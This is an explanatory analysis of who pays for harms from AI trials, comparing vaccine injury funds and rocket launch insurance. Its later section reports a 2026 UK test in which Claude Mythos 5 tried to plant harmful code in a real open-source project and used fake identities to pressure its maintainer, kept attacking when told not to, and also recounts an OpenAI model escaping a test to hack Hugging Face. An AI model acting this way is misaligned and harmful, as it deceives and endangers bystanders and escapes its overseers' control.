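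Claimants must generally apply within a year of receiving the product, even if their first symptoms appear after that deadline. Unless their injury is on an official table, they must prove that the product directly caused it, using "compelling, reliable, valid" evidence. HRSA has written tables for smallpox and pandemic flu products, but *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, reported in May that COVID-19 products still had none.

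HRSA staff decide the claim without a hearing. If they refuse it, the claimant may ask for a second review but may not submit new documents or go to court. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found in *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation* that review panels had considered 392 such requests by July 2024 and reversed three decisions.

The latest counts come from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026):

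| | VICP, at 1 August 2026 | CICP, at 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Money voted by Congress |
| Deadline for an injury claim | Three years from first symptom | One year from use of the product |
| Proof for an injury not on a table | More likely than not | Compelling evidence of direct cause |
| Lawyers' fees | Usually paid | Not paid |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
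| Lost earnings | Actual and expected | Up to $50,000 a year |
| Review by a court | Yes | No |
| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,760 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
| Claims found eligible | 13,310 (50%) | 149 (1.9%) |
| Average time to a decision | Two to three years | Two years for claims that reached medical review, as of June 2024 |

Only 90 of the 149 eligible CICP claimants had received money. KFF, counting slightly earlier, found 81 payments totalling more than $13 million. Three people received about $10 million of that, while 60 received less than $10,000 each.

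### Why the results differ

Almost three quarters of CICP refusals were for missing medical records or a missed deadline. Claimants without a paid lawyer are probably more likely to make these mistakes. Sweden avoids some of these mistakes by letting injured people authorise its drug injury insurer to collect their records.

Paperwork explains only part of the difference. HRSA refused another 1,682 claims because the evidence was too weak or the claimant had no covered injury. It approved 149, so only 8% of the claims that seem to have been judged on medical grounds succeeded.

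Settlements explain part of the remaining difference between VICP and CICP. In about 59% of successful VICP claims filed from 2006 to 2024, the government agreed to pay without accepting that the vaccine had caused the injury. It has a reason to settle because a special master might rule against it. Under CICP, HRSA makes the final decision itself, so it has little to gain from settling.

CICP also had to judge claims about new products with little evidence about their rare side effects. It had four employees when the pandemic began and then received more than 13,000 claims. A tax on each dose would have raised more money as vaccinations increased, but CICP had to wait for Congress to provide funding.

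Americans received more than 670 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, and many recipients would have fallen ill soon afterwards anyway, so a low approval rate doesn't prove that HRSA wrongly refused thousands of people. But the short deadline and the missing table must exclude some people whom a vaccine did hurt.

### Tran's fund for AI sandboxes

Tran compares five sandbox programmes and finds that none commits the government to share the cost of injuries. Utah's law excludes state liability. The rules of the EU, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Saudi Arabia and Brazil do not explicitly address state liability, so an injured person depends on the ordinary law on suing public bodies.

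Tran proposes a state-backed no-fault fund for people hurt by sandbox trials, and gives four reasons: the state helps to create the risk, victims would avoid problems of proof, small firms could afford to take part, and the public would trust trials more. Tran also cites the spread of vaccine injury schemes from 28 countries in 2019 to more than 130 in 2021. Those figures overstate the number of new schemes, because a single international scheme, COVAX, covered 92 countries. GAO counts only nine national programmes created during the pandemic.

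### The state's share of responsibility

A sandbox regulator chooses the firms, sets the conditions and may waive fines for those that follow its guidance. Tran argues that the state therefore helps produce the risk, and also endorses it by promoting AI as a public benefit.

The argument that the state should share the loss is most convincing when the regulator's own decision contributes to the injury. If a Spanish authority approves the speed of a lift door and a door closing at that speed crushes a courier's arm, it seems fair for the state to bear some of the loss. The argument is weaker when the regulator only permits a test and watches it. Governments also approve medicines and license drivers, and people don't normally expect them to pay for every side effect and crash.

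Making the state pay because it supervises could also discourage supervision. A finance ministry could cut its exposure by leaving sandbox firms largely alone, as Australia's financial regulator did. Basing the state's share on its decision to allow the trial would be safer, because the state would then save nothing by neglecting the trial afterwards.

The case for public funding is also stronger for vaccination than for an AI prescription service, because vaccinating one person often protects others. Tran has since acknowledged, in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), that it is unresolved whether public money should underwrite private technology that does not clearly produce a public good.

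The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) is a poor precedent for charging taxpayers, since a tax on manufacturers funds it. The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) is the American fund that relies on general public money.

### Proof of causation

Tran also argues that a no-fault fund would spare victims from having to show what went wrong inside an AI system or which of several firms was responsible. The bus passengers in Tallinn, for example, would not have to prove from the delivery robot's telemetry that its operator was careless.

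Claimants would still have to show that the AI system caused their harm. That is easy after a collision with a robot but much harder after a medical or financial decision, as the VICP's long disputes suggest. An injury table works for vaccines because each recipient gets a known dose on a known date, and researchers can compare millions of people who did and did not receive it. An AI system, by contrast, may change with every software update.

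A table for AI harms could also make the fund pay for many injuries the AI did not cause. Suppose Utah presumed that the software caused any serious bleed within 90 days of an AI renewal of apixaban, a blood thinner. In the drug's main trial, about 2% of patients a year had a major bleed under ordinary medical care. If 10,000 patients used the AI service for a year, the fund might face 200 claims even if the software made no mistakes. At $400,000 each, those claims would cost $80 million.

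A narrower table could work better. The fund might presume causation only if the system failed to ask about bleeding risks, or if a robot touched a pedestrian. The regulator could write the table for each trial from the risks in the firm's application. It could also require the developer to send its logs straight to the fund, so that claims don't fail because records are missing. Claimants would still need individual proof for unexpected harms, which trials are partly meant to discover.

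Tran may be right that one firm cannot repair systemic damage such as disinformation, political polarisation or widespread discrimination, but a fund that pays individuals cannot repair most of it either. The fund could reimburse a rejected loan applicant for the extra interest she paid on another loan, if someone showed that a fair system would have approved her, but nobody could calculate what each voter lost because AI-generated lies made politics worse.

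### Protecting small firms without making them careless

Tran sees the fund partly as a subsidy for small firms, especially in poorer countries, which might otherwise avoid sandboxes for fear of a ruinous claim. The vaccine lawsuits drove manufacturers away, but Tran concedes that there is no clear evidence yet that liability is holding back AI innovation. Governments in poorer countries may also struggle to finance a fund.

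The fund would protect a small firm from ruin only if it replaced lawsuits or reimbursed the firm. Either could make the firm less careful. Tran replies that deterrence and compensation are separate aims, so a government can keep firms careful by other means while a fund pays the victims. That is correct in principle, and Shavell's economic analysis supports it. But Tran does not specify the other means, and sandboxes often waive the most obvious one, administrative fines. Tran criticises those waivers for weakening deterrence, and a fund that also relieved firms of paying damages would weaken it further.

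The outcome depends on who finances the fund. Take the earlier firm with $3 million in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50 million accident. It can halve that chance with a $2,000 safeguard. If the fund pays every victim in full and replaces lawsuits, the firm's choice looks like this:

| Who finances the fund | What the safeguard saves the firm | Worth $2,000 to the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | Nothing | No |
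| Every firm pays a flat levy of $50,000 a trial | Nothing | No |
| Each firm pays a levy equal to its trial's expected harm | $25,000 | Yes |
| The firm repays the fund after any accident, up to its assets | $1,500 | No |
| The firm repays the fund only if it was careless, up to its assets | $3,000 | Yes |

A flat levy would still discourage trials that aren't worth their risk. A firm that expected to earn $20,000 from a trial wouldn't pay a $50,000 levy to run it. But the levy would give the firm no reason to make the trial safer.

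The vaccine tax has the same weakness because it does not vary with risk. Flu and rotavirus vaccines both carry a 75-cent tax, although flu vaccines have led to about three successful claims per million doses and rotavirus vaccines to 0.4. This matters less for vaccines because regulators examine their safety before manufacturers can sell them. An AI sandbox may relax safety rules, so it needs levies or repayments that reward care.

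A levy based on expected harm would work best if officials could estimate the risk, but they will often know too little about a new system. Making careless firms repay the fund may be more practical. The fund would pay the victim first and then argue with the developer about fault. Its lawyers could hire experts and learn from earlier cases, which a victim can't easily do alone. The repayment rule would work less well if the sandbox had left the developer's standard of care unclear.

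### Public trust

People may accept a risky trial more readily if they know someone will pay for mistakes. Tran also expects developers to report problems more openly when a report is less likely to lead to a lawsuit. The fund could publish its claims so regulators can see which systems keep hurting people. This would be valuable in Chicago, where residents still collect many of their own reports about delivery robots.

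However, trust depends on how the fund treats claimants. A fund that rejects 98% of claims, allows no court appeal and publishes little about its reasons could easily make people more suspicious.

Even a more generous fund can become a political target. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has accused the VICP of corruption, without evidence, according to KFF. Some advocates linked to him want to add as many as 300 conditions to its table. If the government presumed, despite the lack of evidence, that vaccines caused a condition as common as autism, the claims could bankrupt the fund. Claimants would probably push to expand a table of AI injuries, and developers would probably push to narrow it.

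### What the proposal leaves open

Tran leaves the fund's design open because countries have different legal and welfare systems. Tran's *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (2025), a shorter companion paper, lists the main unanswered questions: whether the fund would replace lawsuits or add to them, how much the state could afford, and how the state and industry would divide the cost. Tran also proposes no deadlines, payment limits or rules on whether bystanders qualify.

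For victims, the most important of these questions is whether they could still sue. Under a fund like the VICP, the Utah patient with $400,000 in losses after her stomach bleed would have three years to claim and a lawyer at no cost to her. Under one like the CICP, she would have a year from the renewal date, would need compelling evidence that the renewal caused the bleed, and could recover at most $50,000 a year in lost earnings. If that fund also barred her from suing Doctronic, she could be worse off than she is now.

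Letting injured people choose between the fund and a lawsuit would protect them better, but it would do less for small firms. People with strong evidence and large losses would tend to sue, so firms would still face the claims most likely to ruin them. As a compromise, the fund could pay first, with lawsuits allowed only for losses above its limit. A firm could then insure against the remaining claims, if an insurer would sell it a policy.

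A fund for AI trials could also be too small to cover an early accident. Manufacturers distribute about 300 million doses of VICP-covered vaccines a year, so the number of claims is fairly predictable. The trust fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, enough for almost 15 years at that year's spending. An AI sandbox might run only 20 trials a year. If each carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50 million accident, a levy of $50,000 a trial would raise $1 million a year, which matches the expected annual loss. But if an accident happened in the third year, the fund would hold at most $3 million, or 6% of what the victims needed.

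Sweden shares such losses in another way. Its drug companies own an insurer that has compensated people for drug injuries since 1978, and 99.7% of the companies and organisations that supply medicines there are shareholders. Injured people have ten years to claim. AI developers could form a similar pool across many sandboxes and countries, which would spread the cost of a rare accident more widely, though a pool of 20 start-ups would still need a much wealthier backer.

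## Rocket launches, where government stands behind private insurance

A pool of AI start-ups would need a wealthy backer, and the US government has offered to act as one for commercial rocket launches since 1988. A launch company insures against the largest loss that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considers reasonably likely. If an accident costs more, the government may pay much of the rest, but only if Congress provides the money.

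Commercial launch also operates under a kind of exemption. The FAA licenses launches and reviews the danger to people on the ground, but Congress has restricted its power to regulate the safety of the people on board. Passengers therefore get mainly a warning, while bystanders are still protected by safety rules and insurance. In 2026 the FAA proposed waiving requirements under 13 laws for launch licences and permits, but it can waive only requirements that are not necessary to protect public safety. The SANDBOX Act, by contrast, would let agencies waive rules that protect bystanders as well as customers.

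### The learning period

Congress created the restriction on passenger safety rules in 2004 to let a young industry develop before regulators told it how to build its craft. This "learning period" was supposed to last eight years. After several extensions, it now ends on 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), so it will have lasted about 23 years.

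Until then, the FAA can restrict a design or practice only after it has seriously injured someone or contributed to an event that could easily have done so. The agency has more power over crew, because they help keep the public safe. Companies must warn passengers in writing about the risks and tell them that the government has not certified the spacecraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*.

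No passenger has died on a US commercial spaceflight, but a 2014 test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo killed one pilot and injured another. The RAND Corporation recommended in 2023 that Congress let the learning period expire. An industry committee disagreed in April 2025, saying new rules were not urgent while so few people fly. Critics reply that repeated extensions have removed the pressure on companies to write their own safety standards.

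The FAA has admitted that its indicators of the industry's readiness have no measurable thresholds. Without such thresholds, companies can always argue that it is too early to regulate. Utah's agreement with Legion Health at least specifies how often the AI must agree with physicians before they review less of its work.

### The layers of payment

Before a launch, the FAA calculates the "maximum probable loss". eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* defines this as the largest loss to the public that has at least a 1-in-10-million chance of happening. For government property and personnel, the threshold is 1 in 100,000. The company must insure itself for these amounts, up to $500 million for the public and $100 million for government property. These ceilings are lower if insurers will not sell that much coverage at a reasonable price.

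Suppose the FAA's model gives a launch a 1-in-a-million chance of doing at least $60 million of harm to the public, and a 1-in-10-million chance of doing at least $150 million. The company must then buy $150 million of cover, the launch's "maximum probable loss". The FAA's *Financial Responsibility* warns that this is not the maximum possible loss.

The government covers claims above the required insurance, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017) put that limit at $3.1 billion in 2017 dollars, and inflation has since raised it to roughly $4 billion. The company pays anything above that. The government coverage applies only to licences for which the FAA receives a complete application by 30 September 2028, although Congress has extended this deadline many times.

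The government does not pay automatically. Unless Congress has already set funds aside, the President must send it a compensation plan within 90 days of a court determination that claims may exceed the insurance. The statute requires the Senate to consider the plan under a fast procedure but sets no such timetable for the House. The text in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* also limits the plan for a single accident to $1.5 billion, with no adjustment for inflation. Read literally, this limit means Congress would need another law to pay the rest of the $4 billion.

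Suppose the rocket in the example veers off course and hits a fuel depot, causing $3 billion of harm. The company has $200 million in assets and only the required insurance. If the victims win all their claims, their compensation depends on Congress:

| What Congress does | Insurer pays | Government pays | Company pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays up to the full ceiling | $150m | $2,850m | Nothing | Nothing |
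| Approves a plan for $1.5 billion | $150m | $1,500m | $200m | $1,150m |
| Pays nothing | $150m | Nothing | $200m | $2,650m |

If the harm were $6 billion, the company would still owe about $1.85 billion even after the government paid its maximum, and it could pay almost none of that.

The statute excludes flights under experimental permits from the government layer, though the company must still insure up to the maximum probable loss. These permits are for reusable suborbital vehicles, which reach space without going into orbit, and companies can use them to test new designs. An orbital rocket needs a full licence even for its first test, so the government layer does cover some highly experimental flights. A government that copied the scheme for AI would have to decide whether to cover prototypes, since sandboxes mostly test those.

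The insurance requirements for launches are stricter than those in the AI and car trials. The insurer must pay even if the launch company goes bankrupt or stops paying its premium. The policy limit applies to each launch, whereas California's $5 million seems to apply to the whole company. A launch company that wants to self-insure must show that it has set the money aside, which neither California nor Utah clearly requires.

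Launch insurance policies can end soon after the flight, usually 30 days after an orbital rocket releases its payload. Under the rules, the government layer then starts at the first dollar of a claim. This could matter if a spent rocket stage fell on a house a year later.

### Who gives up the right to sue

Everyone involved in a launch must agree not to sue the others, even for carelessness. If a faulty valve destroys a $300 million satellite, the satellite's owner can't recover the loss from the launch company or the valve maker, so it needs its own insurance. Each company also takes responsibility for injuries to its own employees. With these waivers, several companies don't each need to insure the same satellite, and the launch company's liability policy remains available for claims by the public. The waivers do not apply to wilful misconduct.

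Passengers waive their claims against the government and, under a temporary provision, against the launch company. A passenger must also promise to cover the government's losses if someone else sues it over her injury or death. If careless maintenance killed her, her family might have to rely on her life insurance. European drug trials, by contrast, have a compensation system for volunteers.

Members of the public who are not involved in the launch do not waive any claims. But the insurer and the government pay only successful claims, so a bystander must still show that someone is legally responsible. This is probably easier to show for falling debris than for most AI harms, because US courts often apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and a rocket launch may qualify.

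Foreign victims can also be compensated under a 1972 treaty. It requires a country that launches a space object to pay for damage the object does on the ground abroad, even if no one was careless. The victim's government makes the claim. The treaty does not cover Americans harmed by an American rocket. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million.

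### How good the loss estimates are

GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012) reported that no claim from a commercial launch anywhere in the world had reached the layer of coverage that governments provide above private insurance. The US government is not known to have paid a launch claim since. When a SpaceX Starship broke up over the Turks and Caicos Islands in January 2025, the reported damage included one car.

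This record is reassuring, but it is too short to confirm a 1-in-10-million estimate. The FAA licensed about 676 launches and reentries from 1989 to 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). Even if none of them caused a large loss, that would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 225. Showing that it is below the FAA's threshold of 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million launches without a large loss. The estimate therefore has to come from a model of how rockets fail and where the pieces land.

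GAO has criticised that model for years. The FAA values each casualty, meaning a death or serious injury, at $3 million, a figure it has used since 1988 and which GAO thinks is probably too low. Adjusting for inflation alone would raise it to about $8 million. For an accident with 30 casualties, that would increase the estimated loss from $90 million to $240 million. By keeping the old value, the FAA shifts the $150 million difference from the company's insurance to the government layer.

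Other errors made the required insurance too high. The FAA used to assume an unrealistic accident with too many casualties, until it switched in 2016 to simulating a range of possible failures. It also reduced its estimates of property damage. GAO found that both corrections tended to lower insurance requirements, while the FAA delayed the one that would raise them because it gave priority to other work, such as reviewing licence applications.

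GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) added that the FAA had not re-examined its probability thresholds after changing the model. An industry committee re-examined them in the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024). It recommended a threshold of 1 in a million for harm to the public and wanted to keep the $3 million casualty value, although the FAA and an earlier advisory committee had favoured $5 million. In the fuel depot example, the recommended threshold would cut the required insurance from $150 million to $60 million, and the government would take on the other $90 million.

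The committee had an interest in cheaper insurance, but its complaint about secrecy was fair. The FAA refused it full access to the reports behind the calculations, so companies can't easily check an estimate or learn which changes to a rocket would reduce it. The FAA planned to propose new rules in early 2026, but the rules in force that August still used the old threshold.

### Whether the scheme subsidises risk

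Supporters argue that the government layer lets new companies enter a business in which one accident could ruin them. They also point to foreign competition. In 2012 GAO found that China, France and Russia all promised unlimited coverage for losses above a launch company's insurance. Another argument is that the treaty already requires the US government to pay for some damage abroad, and the insurance requirement makes companies cover part of it.

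If the FAA's estimates are right, a launch has less than a 1-in-10-million chance of causing a loss that exceeds the required insurance, unless the $500 million ceiling has lowered the requirement. At that chance, the subsidy's expected cost to the government would be at most $400 a launch, even if every such loss used the whole $4 billion. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected cost could be $40,000 a launch.

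The yearly cost also depends on the number of launches. *U.S. Space Dominance* (Inman, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government expects to support more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030. At that rate, the yearly cost would be at most $400,000 using the FAA's threshold and up to $40 million using the more pessimistic one.

The objection is that taxpayers provide this cover for free when companies could buy more of it themselves. In 2012 the required insurance averaged $99 million, although insurers were generally willing to cover up to $500 million per launch. Premiums were about 1% of the cover, so an average policy cost around $1 million. The 2024 committee replied that requiring $300 million to $400 million across the whole industry would probably be unachievable. The objection and the reply could both be right, because many more rockets fly now than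 in 2012, and one large loss could quickly make insurers raise prices or withdraw.

Free cover can also make companies less careful about the worst accidents. The effect should be greatest for companies worth many billions, which would otherwise have to pay the whole loss, and smaller for an undercapitalised start-up, which can lose only its own assets with or without the cover. SpaceX conducts about five in six US launches, so most of the free cover goes to a company that liability could deter quite well.

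The FAA's safety review limits this problem, since a company needs more than insurance to be allowed to launch. But the agency also has a legal duty to promote the industry, which is awkward because it decides how much insurance the industry must buy.

The government will not pay for harm that results from a licensee's wilful misconduct. This avoids rewarding misconduct, but it may leave bystanders with only the licensee's insurance and assets to claim against. The government could instead pay the victims and then recover what it could from the licensee.

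### What an AI regulator would need

To copy the scheme, an AI regulator would need a credible estimate of the largest probable loss. The FAA can estimate this for a launch because it knows the rocket, the launch site, the flight path and roughly how many people live beneath it. A regulator could make a similar calculation for a driverless truck on a fixed route. The harm from an AI agent with internet access would be harder to estimate because it depends on what the agent can reach, how people misuse it and how many copies share the same fault.

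The regulator could make the estimate easier by limiting the trial. For Doctronic, it could set the number of patients and the list of drugs, then estimate how many people one software fault could injure before a physician noticed. It should also publish its method so that insurers and outside researchers can challenge it. For most AI systems, the risk can't be estimated precisely enough to justify a threshold of 1 in 10 million. A more realistic threshold, such as 1 in 1,000, would leave the government to pay for many more accidents.

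A similar scheme for AI would also have to specify which losses it covers. The launch scheme covers bodily injury and damage to tangible property, so a direct copy would pay nothing to a pensioner whose savings an AI adviser lost.

A bad estimate could cost the government a lot, even for a small trial. The AI firm in the earlier examples runs a trial with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50 million accident. If the regulator overlooked that risk and required only $5 million of insurance, the government would take on the other $45 million. Its expected cost would be $45,000 per trial. If the FAA's estimates are right, that is more than 100 times the most the government should expect to pay for a rocket launch.

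## Government tests of frontier models and the UK incident of July 2026

Under the US launch scheme, the government can help pay for a private company's accident, but in July 2026 a British government body came close to causing an accident itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of several frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to get harmful code into a real, unrelated open-source software project. It also created false online identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no real-world harm.

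This was a supervised government test, and no regulator had granted it a sandbox exemption from any rule. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the model's actions broke its terms of service. The question of who pays still arises, because the maintainer was a bystander, while other people had chosen the risk and held the evidence.

### What the institute found

The models had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that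 nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected. Security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour.

In October the institute published a closer study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation, adding as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it directly, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models they compared frequently showed this mismatch between their answers and their actions.

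A tester would now struggle to argue that instructing a model to stay within bounds is a sufficient precaution. AISI (2026) likewise concludes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

### A claim against the institute

Suppose a maintainer in the same position had accepted the code, and it had damaged her computer and disrupted her work. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so she would sue the government. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the government liable for its employees' carelessness in much the same way as a private employer. A model isn't an employee, so she would have to show that institute staff were careless in setting up or watching the test.

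She would first need to show that they owed her a duty of care. A useful precedent is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), in which young offenders escaped while the officers supervising them slept, and damaged a nearby yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty, because the officers had control of the offenders and the damage was a likely result of leaving them unwatched.

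The maintainer's case may be easier than the yacht owner's. The offenders made their own choices, but the law doesn't treat a model as a person, so a court could regard it as the institute's tool. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), police officers knocked over an elderly woman while arresting a suspected drug dealer. The Supreme Court confirmed that public bodies, like anyone else, must take care not to injure people by their own actions.

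The institute would probably argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. It wrote in August that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity. But a claimant generally has to show only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not its extent or the exact way it happened. Damage to a stranger's computer seems to have been foreseeable, because staff were testing whether the models could attack computers, had removed the filters that discourage attacks, and had connected the models to the internet.

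The dates could strengthen her argument. In July, OpenAI revealed that its own system had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). Her lawyers would want to know whether the institute's staff had heard about this before 25 July. Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents on 30 July, which was too late to serve as a warning.

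She would also have to prove that the institute took too little care, and its own incident report would help her. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also implied that the task could not be solved within its intended limits.

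The institute could reply that other evaluators commonly tested models under the same conditions. As with the tugs that had no radios, common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive evidence.

After the incident, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests. An English court would not treat these improvements as proof that the old arrangements were careless, but they could defeat one defence. The Compensation Act 2006 lets a court consider whether a precaution would have prevented a desirable activity, so the institute might argue that strict controls would have made its tests useless. That argument would be hard to maintain, because the institute resumed most testing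 with the new controls about two months later.

### Losing money without losing property

Even if the institute was careless, English negligence law might not cover most of the maintainer's loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut a cable that supplied power to a factory. The factory's owner recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the profit on that metal, but nothing for the other production lost while the power was off. Courts call the unrecoverable part pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to her property.

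With invented figures, the maintainer's losses might divide like this:

| Loss | Amount | Recoverable in negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing her damaged computer | £2,000 | Probably |
| Freelance income lost while the computer is out of use | £6,000 | Probably |
| Time spent checking code that turns out to be undamaged | £8,000 | Probably not |
| A sponsor withdraws from the project | £30,000 | Probably not |

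She would recover £8,000 of £46,000, or about 17%. She might get less if the code had deleted files but left the computer working, because a court would have to decide whether that counts as property damage. If the files were on a cloud company's servers, the damaged property might not be hers.

Firms that use the project's software could lose far more than she did. If 200 firms each lost £10,000 by shutting down a system for a day as a precaution, they would lose £2 million in total and probably recover none of it through negligence claims. Courts limit these claims partly because one careless act can cost a great many people money. That concern is reasonable when someone cuts a cable, but the limit also excludes much of the harm an AI agent is likely to do.

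A claim for deceit over the false identities could cover purely financial losses, but it would require a defendant who knew that a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Nobody at the institute seems to have known about the statements when the model made them. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over contracts made by trading software, Singapore's top court looked at the programmer's state of mind. If an English court did the same, it would reject the maintainer's deceit claim.

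Data protection law could be more useful. The model researched the project's maintainers, which may have involved processing their personal data. British law allows compensation for financial loss and distress caused by a data protection breach. The maintainer would have to show that the institute was responsible for the processing, that it broke the rules, and that the breach caused her loss.

### A claim against the developer

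Anthropic supplied the model but did not control the test. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes this incident from the three the company had disclosed in July, in which its models reached the internet because an outside evaluator had misconfigured the test environment. In the UK incident, AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. This favors Anthropic on liability, because AISI made the decision that let the model reach the maintainer. However, Anthropic knew that its filters would be off, and internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time.

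A manufacturer can owe a duty to strangers injured by its product, but their claim is weaker when the manufacturer reasonably expects an expert to examine the product first. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the institute so that experts could look for dangers. The maintainer's strongest argument would therefore be that Anthropic knew about a particular danger and failed to warn of it.

Anthropic would hold most of the evidence for that. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training, which is meant to make it act as its developer intends, may work less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions. They say that testing this explanation would require detailed information about the training. The maintainer would need a court order to get that information.

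Britain's strict product liability law would probably not help her much. It is doubtful that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software supplied without a physical product, and the Act excludes purely financial losses and damage to business property.

If both the institute and Anthropic were liable for the same damage, she could recover the full amount from either. She would probably choose the government, which cannot go bankrupt. Taxpayers would then bear the loss unless the department recovered a share from Anthropic.

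A contract between the government and the developer could settle in advance how they would split any compensation. The terms that Järviniemi and colleagues describe cover who could read the unredacted records of the incident, not who would pay for harm. Any indemnity in a separate testing agreement would bind only the parties to it, so it could not remove the maintainer's claim. Treasury rules generally require departments to tell Parliament before they take on large, unusual liabilities, so a large indemnity for a developer should appear in some public record.

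Developers are in a strong position to ask for such a promise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to demand models and relies on goodwill. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September without submitting it to the institute. If developers had to pay for accidents in tests they did not control, more of them might decline to submit their models.

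### The American lawsuits over OpenAI's tests

American courts may rule on similar questions before British ones. On 29 September 2026 a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The group relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars developers and users of AI from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers the suit "completely without merit".

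If the maintainer sued Anthropic in California, this law would remove only one of the company's defenses. Anthropic could still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack or that the institute's decisions caused her loss. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

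California's computer crime law, which the advocacy group also cites, would cover her losses better than English negligence law. It lets the owner of a hacked computer recover the reasonable cost of checking whether anything was altered. But the claimant must show that the defendant acted knowingly, which a developer whose model did something unexpected would deny.

California's attorney general also sued OpenAI in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI supplied the models and ran the test environment, so it can't blame a separate tester as Anthropic could. The civil penalties would punish OpenAI but would not compensate Hugging Face.

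Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, offered the Associated Press a comparison with a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison is harsher on developers than it sounds, because in England and much of the United States a tiger's keeper is generally liable for the injuries it causes even if the cage was locked. No court has applied that rule to an AI model, and a judge would probably want a legislature to decide first.

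### When an injured person can sue a public body

The maintainer has a plausible claim against AISI mainly because AISI ran the test itself. A regulator that only permits someone else's test is much harder to sue. AISI is not a regulator and, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

In Britain, a public body does not usually owe a duty to protect people from harm by others merely because it has the power to do so. In *Poole Borough Council v GN* (2019), the council had arranged housing for a mother and her two children next to neighbours who then harassed them for years. The Supreme Court held that the council owed the children no duty in negligence. By the same reasoning, a regulator that approves a delivery robot trial would not normally owe a duty to a pedestrian the robot hits. It might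 owe one if it had taken responsibility for her safety or had made the trial more dangerous, for example by insisting on an unsafe speed.

Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, has much stronger protection. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, nobody can recover damages from it for how it performs its functions, unless it acted in bad faith or breached the Human Rights Act. If the FCA carelessly admitted a fraudulent firm to its sandbox, a customer who lost her savings could not sue the regulator for negligence.

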